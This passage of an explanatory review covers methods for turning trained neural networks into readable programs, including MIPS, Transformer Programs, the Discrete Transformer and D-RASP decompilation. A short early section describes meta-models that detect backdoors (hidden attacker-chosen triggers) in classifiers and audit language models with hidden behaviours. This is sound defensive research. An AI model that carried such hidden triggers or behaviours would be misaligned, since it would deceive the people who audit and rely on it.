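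David Atkinson ran a similar test on image classifiers in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024). Each of 60,000 networks learned to distinguish one of 1,000 image classes from the rest, and a meta-model was trained to identify that class from the network's weights. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves a network's behaviour unchanged as long as their connections move with them. When Atkinson added many copies of the networks reordered in this way to the training data, the meta-model ranked the correct class first for 71% of new networks.

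Atkinson then reordered neurons without moving their connections to match. This scrambles what the network does but preserves statistics such as the spread of weights in each layer. A meta-model that had learned only to recognise behaviour should have dropped to chance. The actual meta-model's accuracy fell as more layers were scrambled, but with one layer scrambled it was still much better than chance. It was apparently relying partly on what the networks did and partly on the statistics of their weights, and a learned decompiler could do the same.

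### Reading weights from ordinary training

Meta-models can extract some information from networks trained in the ordinary way. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) describes one that detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an output an attacker chose. It was trained on about 4,000 image classifiers, some of them with backdoors. It was over 99% accurate when the test triggers were of the same kind as those in training, and had some success with other kinds. Atkinson reports that Langosco and colleagues also used meta-models to generate RASP code, but from networks compiled by Tracr rather than trained ones.

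Two recent papers use meta-models that read weights from ordinary training, but these answer in words rather than producing a program. *LoRAcles* trains language models to read the small sets of weights added to another language model during fine-tuning and answer questions about them. These models achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly aims to describe in plain language how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights.

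A small experiment by Atkinson comes closer to program extraction. Atkinson trained recurrent networks of 5,000 parameters, each to recognise one of two patterns, either any string of one or more a's or only those with an even number. A meta-model learned to tell from the weights which pattern a network had been trained on. It needed more than 100,000 example networks to do well, though it only had to choose between two known answers.

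There is no evidence yet that a learned decompiler can recover a program from a network trained only on examples. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability*, a forum post, argues that translating weights to code works only because the decompiler was trained on weights compiled from code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that language models can decompile some hand-written weights without special training (described in a later section), but those weights didn't come from ordinary training either.

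The obvious remedy is to train decompilers on more realistic networks. *weight oracles notes* proposes training many networks to behave according to known flow charts, then teaching a meta-model to map the weights back to the charts. But a network that gives the right answers may not follow the steps of its chart, and the meta-model would then learn from a wrong label. The strict training used for InterpBench would make the labels more reliable, but it usually takes at least an hour per network on a GPU. At that rate, a dataset as large as Thurnherr and Riesen's would take one GPU about 60 years.

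## MIPS and the Discrete Transformer: making a network's state discrete and writing it out as Python

The methods in this section convert a network into a program by a fixed procedure, so unlike learned decompilers, they don't need hundreds of thousands of networks whose programs are already known. The procedure works if the network's intermediate values fall into a limited set, such as whole numbers. A researcher can then list what the network does with each value and look for a formula that reproduces the list. MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis) looks for such values in a trained recurrent network. Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer instead restrict the architecture so that training has to produce such values.

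### Finite automata from recurrent networks

Researchers were already extracting simple programs from recurrent networks in the 1990s. These programs were usually finite automata, machines with a finite number of states that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at each a.

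A recurrent network's hidden state is a list of continuous numbers, so the researcher has to decide which hidden states count as the same automaton state. One early method cut the range of each number into equal intervals. With two intervals per number, 8 numbers give 256 regions and 100 numbers give more than 10³⁰. Other methods clustered the hidden states. Both approaches fixed the grouping in advance and could not detect when it was too coarse.

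Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who later designed RASP, found a way to refine the grouping as needed. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), they used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher. The teacher must be able to classify any string and check a proposed automaton. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must supply a string that the automaton misclassifies.

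A trained network can classify strings, but it can't check whether an automaton matches it, so Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton to compare with the one from L*. They build it by grouping the network's hidden states, starting with all of them in one group. When the two automata disagree about a string, the network's classification shows which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits one of the groups in two. This continues until the automata agree or the method reaches a time limit, which is needed because some automata grow to more than 30,000 states. Agreement doesn't prove that the automata match the network on every string.

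The method produced strings that some networks misclassified despite 100% accuracy on both the training and test data, showing that these networks had not learned the intended rule.

Automata are awkward for arithmetic because they need a separate state for each value they might have to store. A network that adds each number to the one before it has to store the previous number. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, an automaton needs at least 100 states to do this, while a Python program needs one variable.

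### How MIPS works

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, designed MIPS to describe the hidden state with a few variables and its changes with formulas. MIPS starts from a task, given as lists of inputs with the correct outputs, and trains a recurrent network on it:

h(i) = f(h(i−1), x(i))

y(i) = g(h(i))

Here f updates the hidden state, g computes the output from it, and both are MLPs.

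Small networks are easier to convert, so MIPS looks for the simplest one that does the task perfectly. It varies the number of hidden values and the width and depth of f and g, and ranks the roughly 75 million combinations by simplicity. MIPS trains five networks for each combination it tries. It moves to more complex combinations until one of the networks gets everything right on a test batch, then searches back for a simpler one that also does.

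The second step is to simplify the weights. They usually look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For instance, doubling the weights that produce a hidden value and halving the weights that read it leaves the outputs unchanged. More generally, suppose f is linear, so that f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, and g begins by multiplying h by a matrix U. Any invertible matrix A then gives an equivalent network:

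h → Ah, W → AWA⁻¹, V → AV, b → Ab, U → UA⁻¹

MIPS chooses A to make W as close to diagonal as possible, so that each hidden value depends little on the others. It then simplifies the input weights and constants, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this step, the program for summing the last five numbers contained lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, the program passed each number along a chain of five variables and added them up.

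In the third step, an "integer autoencoder" converts hidden states to whole numbers. If the network has one hidden value, its states might be 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the states are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several hidden values, the states may form a slanted grid with some points missing. MIPS finds the grid with a similar calculation on the areas or volumes of its cells.

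Some networks store bits instead, and their hidden states form clusters. Two bits need four clusters, one for each combination. MIPS tries all 24 ways to match the clusters to the combinations and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

The network's behaviour now fits in a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. The last step is symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces the table. For bits, MIPS can always write out every case in which the result is 1, joined by "or". If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a condition on their sum. It keeps the shortest correct formula. For whole numbers, it first tries a linear formula. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols, using operations such as multiplication, remainder and absolute value.

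### Binary addition, from clusters to code

One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers, reading one digit from each at a time, smallest digits first. The network's hidden states formed four tight clusters. Under the labelling that MIPS chose, one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry, and the table reduces to six cases:

| Carry in | Input digits | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
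| 0 | both 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | one 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | both 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | both 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | one 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | both 1 | 1 | 1 |

The carry out is 1 whenever at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. If p and q are the input digits, this gives the short formula `p + q + carry > 1`. The output digit is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, which Python writes as `p ^ q ^ carry`. MIPS inserts the formulas into a standard loop. With clearer variable names and a shorter loop, the program is:

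```
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    answer = []
    for p, q in zip(first, second):
        digit = p ^ q ^ carry
        carry = p + q + carry > 1
        answer.append(digit)
    return answer
```

To add 6 and 3, the program reads them in binary with the ones digit first, as 0 1 1 0 and 1 1 0 0, followed by zeros. The first pair of digits gives 1 with no carry. The second gives 0 and carries 1, the third does the same, and the fourth gives 1. The output is 1 0 0 1, which is 9.

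This is the method taught in schools, and MIPS found it without any examples of human-written code. Michaud and colleagues then translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, and proved that it agrees with ordinary ten-bit addition on every input.

### Thirty-two tasks out of 62

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved if the program got every answer right. MIPS solved 32 tasks, 14 of which require only adding earlier numbers or copying a recent one. The other solved tasks include computing the parity of all the bits so far, the absolute difference between two numbers, and the position of an object under constant gravity.

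The researchers had left out any task that their recurrent networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the 30 failures came from the extraction. MIPS solved binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and it solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states almost fit a grid, but noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong entries in the table, so no short formula reproduces it exactly. This happened on the task of subtracting the previous number's absolute value from the current number's. A person could still guess the formula from the table. In other cases, the network computes with continuous values, so its hidden states don't form a grid. The tasks that ask for the most frequent number in a list failed for this reason.

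Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, the latest OpenAI model in January 2024. They showed it example lists, asked for a formula and then code, and allowed three attempts. It solved 30 tasks, including 19 that MIPS also solved, and failed 13 that MIPS solved. The result is of historical interest only and does not apply to current models. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), the version published in the journal *Entropy*, says the aim was to show that fully automatic extraction is possible, not to outcompete other ways of generating programs.

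### Correct answers and the network's own steps

A program that solves the task may still compute the answers differently from the network. MIPS has an advantage over a method that uses only inputs and outputs, because it builds its table from the network's hidden states. The program's variables should therefore correspond to something in the network at the end of each step. Within a step, however, MIPS picks the shortest formula that fits, regardless of how the neurons in f compute the result.

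Even the variables depend partly on the method. The program for adding the last two numbers updates its variables like this:

```
next_a = -b + x + 99
next_b = -x + 99
```

The variable `a` is the output, and `b` stores 99 minus the previous number. On the input 5 3 8, `b` takes the values 94, 96 and 91, and the outputs are 5, 8 and 11. The numbering of a grid is arbitrary, because any point can be zero and either direction can count as up, so these values don't show that the network stores numbers backwards. If `b` instead stands for the previous number itself, the updates become `b + x` and `x`, and the resulting program describes the same hidden states equally well.

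Bitwise AND outputs 1 only when both current inputs are 1, which takes one short expression and no memory. The program MIPS printed for it has a formula with six cases and two variables that carry over from step to step. Tracing the program by hand shows that when exactly one input is 1, the value of `a` depends on whether both previous inputs were 0, but this never affects the output.

This trace of the past may be a real quirk of the network that nobody would guess from the task, or an artefact of MIPS splitting one hidden state into two by mistake. Interventions could show which explanation is right, but correct outputs can't. In the binary addition network, for example, a researcher could move the hidden state to the cluster with the same output digit and the opposite carry. If the program is right, the next output digit should flip.

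### Transformer Programs

A recurrent network keeps its memory in one hidden state, where MIPS can look for it. A transformer's intermediate results are spread over many layers and positions, and often overlap in superposition. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid this difficulty by restricting the transformer before they train it:

- The residual stream consists of separate named variables, as in a Tracr network. Each head or MLP adds one variable and leaves the others alone.
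- Each attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. A learned table pairs each query value with a key value, and the head copies from the nearest position that matches.
- Some heads count the matching positions instead of copying from one.
- Each MLP is a lookup table, with two input variables in most of the experiments.

A final classifier adds up a score for each possible answer and picks the highest.

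Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it can't directly choose one variable over another. During training, each head therefore reads a weighted mixture of the variables. Scores become shares as they do in attention, except that each score sᵢ is first divided by a temperature τ. The share of option i is

e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)

With three options scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 10 gives shares of 37%, 33% and 30%. At a temperature of 1, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, and at 0.1 the first option has more than 99.99%. Training adds random noise to the scores so that the network tries different options, and gradually lowers the temperature (annealing). At the end, the network keeps only the highest-scoring option for each choice.

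A fixed procedure then writes each head and MLP as a Python function. The program is guaranteed to match the finished network in both behaviour and mechanism, because it gives the same outputs on every input and its variables are the network's own. This does not guarantee that training finds a good program or that people can understand it.

Friedman and colleagues trained networks on seven small tasks from the original RASP paper. The networks were more than 99% accurate on five tasks, 98.4% on another and 75.7% on the last, which was to list letters by how often they occur. The method also found names of people, places and organisations in news articles, scoring 76.1 on a standard measure, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer.

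The programs were often unlike anything a person would write. One sorting program had about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights, and relied on many rules of thumb. For example, one head looks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds the number, it makes that number a more likely output at that position. This is a reasonable guess for short lists of small numbers, and the program combined enough such guesses to exceed 99% accuracy.

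### High scores and wrong programs

Three years later, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) showed in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* that some of these scores overstated how well the programs worked. Earlier studies had measured the share of individual output positions that were right. When Lee and colleagues counted an answer as right only if every position was right, the best score for ranking numbers by frequency fell from 83% to 16%, and the best score for addition fell from 75% to 3%.

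One program, which had to replace each number in a list with the number of times it occurs, got every test example entirely right but still contained an error. Lee and colleagues found the error by using a solver to search for inputs on which the program fails. Given a list of seven 4s, it output six at each position instead of seven. They could see from the code that the program counted the 4s correctly, but that its classifier could not output "seven" because no training example had needed it. After they added examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers.

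Lee and colleagues used an exact, runnable program to find, explain and fix a failure that sampling had missed.

The frequency-ranking programs, each with 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines, were much harder to understand. Given 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the original program should have answered 4 3 1 but answered 4 4 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a head that correctly counted four 4s. Before the classifier used this count, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 for second place, 15.9 to 15.8. The count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 but the score for 4 by only 1.4. They could therefore explain this one answer, but they did not recover the whole ranking algorithm. Friedman and colleagues had anticipated this problem, suggesting that some programs are better understood as a collection of separate features than as a single algorithm.

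Making the choices discrete can also reduce a network's accuracy. Partway through training on addition, one network got 90.5% of answers right while still using mixtures, but the program extracted at that point got 14.2% of the answers' digit strings right. On another task, all five networks exceeded 99.8% accuracy at their peak, but four lost accuracy as the temperature fell. An exact match is therefore guaranteed only for the final, discrete network. The more accurate network from earlier in training may have relied on the mixtures.

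### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines a restricted transformer with the formula-fitting of MIPS. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of single numbers. Variables can take any value, including fractions, whereas those in Transformer Programs mostly have a fixed set of possible values.

Each attention head selects one position and copies one number from it. The MLP layer is made of small separate networks, each of which normally reads two numbers and outputs one. A linear output head adds up the results with fixed weights. Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1, so each part settles on particular inputs.

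Zhang and colleagues then convert each part separately. For each attention head, they test whether it always attends a fixed number of positions back, or attends to the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each small MLP, they record its inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to search for a matching formula. Finally, they work backwards from the output, substituting these descriptions until only the original inputs remain, and drop variables with very small weights.

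One task is the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two attention heads both learned to copy the previous bit, p. With c for the current bit, the extracted code amounts to

V = 3.57(p − 0.41)(c − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56V + 0.17c + 0.17p

Multiplying this out gives approximately p + c − 2pc. If both bits are 1, this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and if only one is 1, the result is 1. Rounding the output removes the small discrepancies.

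### Results against MIPS

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark. They left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes. The Discrete Transformer's programs scored a perfect 1.00 on 20 tasks, and the paper credits MIPS with 21. At least one method fell short on four:

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
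|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Balanced brackets | failed | 0.98 |
| Binary division by 3 | failed | 0.67 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | failed | 0.02 |

Two of the tasks credited to MIPS, the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, don't appear in its published benchmark. Without them, the totals are 18 and 19 out of 22.

The two methods were also tested on different versions of some tasks. To compute a running total, the recurrent network in MIPS has to carry the total in its hidden state. Zhang and colleagues treat such tasks as next-token prediction, so the network's input includes its earlier outputs. Their program for the running total adds the last output to the next input number, which is nine places back. The program needs no memory of its own, so a perfect score on this task is a smaller achievement than it was for MIPS.

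The Discrete Transformer's clearest advantage is on tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle because it needs a grid or clusters. Zhang and colleagues tested it on five such tasks, including a moving average, the height of a falling object and a damped oscillator. The typical error of the extracted programs ranged from 0.0000004 for the moving average to 0.009 for the falling object.

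The formulas themselves can be misleading. For a running total modulo 3, MIPS printed `(b+a)%3`, where `%` gives the remainder. The Discrete Transformer's program also scored 1.00, but it contains no remainder. If s is the previous total plus the next number, the code simplifies to roughly

0.16s + 0.90 − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53)

For s from 0 to 4, the formula gives values very close to the correct remainders, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. These are the only sums possible with inputs of 0, 1 and 2. At s = 5, the formula gives about 1.4, which rounds to 1, but the correct answer is 2. The search has found a formula that fits the five possible sums but doesn't compute remainders in general.

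The curve also probably doesn't describe how the MLP works, because its formula divides by a variable, which an MLP built from weighted sums and ReLU never does. Symbolic regression checks only that the formula matches the MLP's outputs on the values that occur.

### The price of a restricted architecture

The restrictions affect which program training finds. Zhang and colleagues showed this with the maximum of two numbers. A network with MLPs usually learned to compute p + ReLU(c − p), which adds the difference if the current number is larger. When they removed the MLPs, the network learned an attention head that looks for the larger number and copies it. In another task, the position of an object on a spring, the usual program was

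y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)

When they hid the last two outputs from the network, it learned

y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1)

Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so the two are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues present this as a benefit, because a scientist could steer the network towards a preferred kind of formula. But it means the extracted program reflects the designer's choices as well as the task.

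Some restrictions exclude methods that ordinary transformers use easily. The fraction program from the first section needs one attention head to average over the tokens so far, but a standard Discrete Transformer head can only copy from a single position. Zhang and colleagues could extract a program for averages only after they allowed a head to keep its soft attention and added averaging to the list of operations. In another experiment, small MLPs with two inputs failed on the parity of three bits, but MLPs with three inputs succeeded. Someone who doesn't already know the algorithm may not know which restrictions to relax.

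Restricted networks are also harder to train. Ordinary transformers outperformed Transformer Programs on most of the RASP tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because they could write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks where training failed. Zhang and colleagues have tested only small models, and they expect that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

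These drawbacks may be acceptable to someone who wants a program that does a task. The restricted network or its code can do the task, and nobody needs to know what an ordinary network would have learned. Friedman and colleagues say explicitly that they are designing an interpretable network, not extracting rules from an existing one.

The program is weak evidence about how an ordinary network works. The one-layer transformers in the first section apparently sorted by tallying, while the Transformer Program used rules about which numbers tend to appear where, so we can't learn much about one from the other. The problem is milder for MIPS, whose recurrent networks have no special restrictions. But MIPS chooses the smallest network that does the task perfectly, and a larger one might use a messier method. To learn what an ordinary transformer does, researchers have to start with its own weights,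 as the method in the next section does.

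## Decompiling ordinary small transformers into RASP

Huang and colleagues (ICML 2026) extract programs from small transformers without adapting the architecture or training to make extraction easier. Their method first rewrites a trained transformer exactly as a program in a dialect of RASP. This program is usually far too long to read, so the method then removes whatever it can without changing the outputs much.

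### D-RASP

In the original RASP, `select` either selects a position or doesn't. Attention in a trained transformer is a matter of degree, so Huang and colleagues designed D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), in which `select` gives each pair of positions a score. A program starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`. At every position, each of them holds a list with a 1 for the current token or position and 0 everywhere else. For a query variable q and a key variable k, the score that position i gives to position s is

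α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ · A · k(s)

Here A is a table of numbers in the program. If q and k are both `token`, the score is the entry in the row for the token at i and the column for the token at s. A simpler form of `select` scores each position by its key alone.

`aggregate` adds up one or more sets of scores, converts the totals into shares, and uses the shares to average a variable w:

share(i, s) = e^α(i, s) / Σᵣ e^α(i, r)

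v(i) = Σₛ share(i, s) · w(s)

Both sums cover the positions up to and including i. With no scores, the shares are equal, and if w is `token`, the result is the frequency of each token so far. The fraction program from the first section computes this frequency for the letter "x".

An element-wise operation again represents an MLP. A final operation, `project`, turns a variable into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The program adds up each token's logits and predicts the token with the highest total.

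### One variable for each path

A GPT-2 style transformer begins by adding a list of numbers for the token to a list for its position. The residual stream at the input is therefore E·token + P·pos, where E and P are matrices of weights. An attention head multiplies the stream by two more matrices, Q and K, to get queries and keys. Its score for a pair of positions is

(E·token + P·pos)ᵀ · QᵀK · (E·token + P·pos)

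Multiplying this out gives four terms, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select`. The table for comparing tokens is EᵀQᵀKE, with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product sums over the dimensions of the residual stream, which usually mean nothing individually, so they don't appear in the table.

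The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of `token` and an average of `pos`. The full program for a transformer with one layer and one head, leaving out the tables, is:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
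logits1 = project(token)
logits2 = project(pos)
logits3 = project(a1)
logits4 = project(a2)
logits5 = project(m)
prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
```

In deeper networks, each variable stands for one path, such as the path from the tokens through a head in layer 1 and then a head in layer 3. With four heads per layer, and with each MLP split into a separate part for each input, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the last layer of a four-layer network starts with 2,000. Each of its four heads needs a `select` for every pair of these variables, or 16 million lines in total. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network with four heads.

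The translation has to follow each path's contribution separately, and layer normalisation interferes with this. In GPT-2, layer normalisation repeatedly subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean causes no difficulty, but the standard deviation depends on all the paths together. Suppose one path contributes (1, −1) and another contributes (3, −3). Their total, (4, −4), has a standard deviation of 4, so dividing by it reduces the first path's contribution to (0.25, −0.25). Without the second path, the standard deviation would be 1, and the first path's contribution would stay at (1, −1).

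Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the varying divisor with negligible effect on the outputs:

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) · γ + β  →  (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

Here x̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are weights. The constant γ′ replaces both γ and the divisor. Huang and colleagues prove that if this replacement is exact, the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the transformer. They expected this assumption to be reasonable because Baroni and co-authors had found in 2025 that fine-tuning could make language models satisfy it with little loss of performance. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so that result doesn't show that a network satisfies the assumption without fine-tuning.

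### Cutting the program down

The exact program has a line for every path, whether or not the path affects the answer. To find the paths that matter, the method uses interventions, much as circuit-finding methods do. Each connection in the network has a gate, and closing the gate replaces the signal with a constant that carries no information about the input. Training adjusts the gates to minimise

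KL(original, pruned) + λ · (expected number of open gates)

The first term measures how far the pruned network's predictions are from the original's. The same training chooses the fixed divisors for layer normalisation and the replacement constants, which are chosen so that each removal does as little damage as possible.

Pruning starts with whole connections between heads and MLPs, each of which stands for many lines of the program, then moves on to single paths and finally to single `select` operations. This order avoids writing out all 16 million lines. Larger values of λ give shorter programs that match the network less well. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. *Decompiling Transformers*, an interactive web page by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, lets readers compare the programs produced at different levels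 of pruning.

The next step simplifies the MLPs. Where possible, the method replaces an MLP that mixes several variables with separate MLPs that each take one, and retrains these to preserve the network's outputs. It then compares each MLP with a library of known operations, such as leaving the variable unchanged or turning its largest entry into 1 and the rest into 0. In the finished programs, 88% of the MLP operations took a single path as input, but only 19% matched an operation in the library. For the rest, the researchers studied examples of their inputs and outputs.

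A second library contains patterns for the tables in `select` and `project`. The pattern `k==q`, for example, has a large number wherever the key equals the query and 0 elsewhere. These patterns replaced 34% of the `select` tables and 30% of the `project` tables. The method trains the remaining tables towards zeros and whole numbers to make them easier to read.

This last round of training rewards correct answers to the task rather than agreement with the network, though it stops if agreement falls too far. Because of this training and the retrained MLPs, parts of the finished program are new and only resemble the network's own. The program's paths come from the network, but some of its details may be tidier than the original.

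### Programs the method recovered

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The method extracted equivalent programs from the one-layer network with 56 lines and the four-layer network with 16,201,616. Each had just three lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k), special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the string is o b r o, with a start marker before it and a separator after it. At the separator, the first line averages over six tokens, so o has a frequency of 1/3 and b, r and the two markers have 1/6 each. The second line multiplies the letters' frequencies by 10,000 and gives the markers no score. So o gets about 3,333, b and r get about 1,667 each, and the program predicts o.

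Copying a string in which no token repeats takes two rounds of attention:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==BOS))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out), special_op=(uniform selection))
logits2 = project(op=i)
prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2)
```

The first two lines record at each position which token came just before it. The next two find the place where the current token was the previous one, and fetch the token there. On the string 1 3 4 2, the program produces the copy one token at a time:

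| Current token | Fetch the token that followed | Token fetched | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | the start marker (`BOS`) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | separator | end marker |

In the last row, line 5 ignores the separator because it is a special token. Line 6 always adds a small preference for the end marker, so the end marker scores highest when no other token has a high score.

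Researchers call this arrangement an induction head and had already found it by hand in language models. The program needs only one `aggregate` for this task, whereas a circuit would have to connect the answer to every position, because the matching token could be anywhere in the string.

The finished copying program solved practically every test string but agreed with the network on only 94%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the network was also more than 99% accurate at every length tested and the two should therefore have agreed more often.

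Another short program handles brackets nested up to four deep, written as "a" for opening and "b" for closing. It computes the frequencies of a, b and the start marker, and an MLP allows another opening bracket only if

(frequency of a) − (frequency of b) < 4 × (frequency of the start marker)

Since there is exactly one start marker, this is the same as checking that fewer than four brackets are open. After a a a, the frequencies are 3/4, 0 and 1/4, and 3/4 is less than 1, so a fourth bracket is allowed. After a a a a, both sides are 4/5, so a fifth is not. This threshold shrinks as the string grows, so the method still works on longer strings, unlike the fixed threshold that caused errors in the weight-sparse model on long lists.

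Some of the programs need more interpretation. The program for sorting numbers has one `select` that favours the smallest number larger than the current one, so after 4 in the list 10 15 4 9 it picks 9. An MLP then sharpens the result, and predicts the end marker when no larger number exists. Neither the `select`'s table nor the MLP matched a library pattern, so Huang and colleagues had to work out what each did from plots of the numbers. The network generates the sorted list one number at a time, without the ranking or tallying described in the first section.

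### Length generalisation and short programs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test a conjecture, proposed by Zhou and co-authors in 2024, that transformers work on longer inputs than they saw in training when the task has a short RASP program. Later work made the idea more precise with C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. For example, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express a given regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise). In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably on the languages C-RASP can express, but their accuracy collapsed on longer strings from the others.

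This evidence is about tasks and doesn't show what happens inside a network. D-RASP connects the two, because Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, without `pos` and with rounded numbers, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. If the conjecture is right about the mechanism, a network that generalises should contain a short program that the method can find.

They trained small transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150. The tasks were 11 algorithmic ones, such as copying and sorting, and 17 formal languages, in which the network had to mark every symbol that could come next. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best across many settings. They measured the match on random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

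| | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, did not generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, did not generalise | 3 | 0 |

They also tested other networks on some of the algorithmic tasks. Again, all the networks that generalised could be decompiled and none of the others could. Size doesn't explain the difference, since both groups included four-layer networks.

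Some of the failures are unsurprising. The addition network, for example, was right only half the time even at the lengths it was trained on, so there was no reason to expect it to contain a correct addition program.

The 90% threshold applies to the pruned network, before the library patterns are substituted, so the readable program can fall below it. The match dropped from 92% to 80% for one network that finds the majority in three interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts from one number to another. On average, though, the match stayed at about 95% after the replacements. Testing on random inputs may also miss rare disagreements, as it missed the errors that Lee and colleagues found.

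Huang and colleagues then trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks, changing only the random starting point:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different pruned networks | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Interleaved majority | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
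| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversing, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

On the most-frequent-letter task, the ten networks had seven different arrangements of working parts after pruning, but the method produced the same program for all of them. The program omits which head in which layer does the averaging, a detail that a circuit would record.

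The method can also tell apart networks that behave almost identically. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two points during its training on strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. At both points it was more than 99% accurate, even on the longest strings. The earlier version matched the two tokens of a pair separately and added the scores, and the later one used an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into a single variable. This difference is good evidence that the programs reflect the networks and not just the task.

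### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues argue that a network that doesn't generalise probably relies on heuristics, so there is no reason to expect a short program in it. They describe the failure to decompile such networks as an "interesting *scientific insight* about transformers", not a failure of the method. But decompilation would also fail if the method missed a program that was there. The ten-network experiment weakens the link between generalisation and successful decompilation, since the method succeeded on at least three networks that didn't generalise and failed on at least three that did. Some of these exceptions may be near misses, because Huang and colleagues counted a network as generalising only if it scored above 90% on the longest inputs.

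In every failure in the main results, no pruned network matched the original on 90% of inputs once constants replaced the varying divisors in layer normalisation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method applies only when this replacement works, but say that in practice it does work for networks that generalise. They concede that this requirement could in theory prevent them from extracting a program, but expect it to do so only for networks that have no short program anyway.

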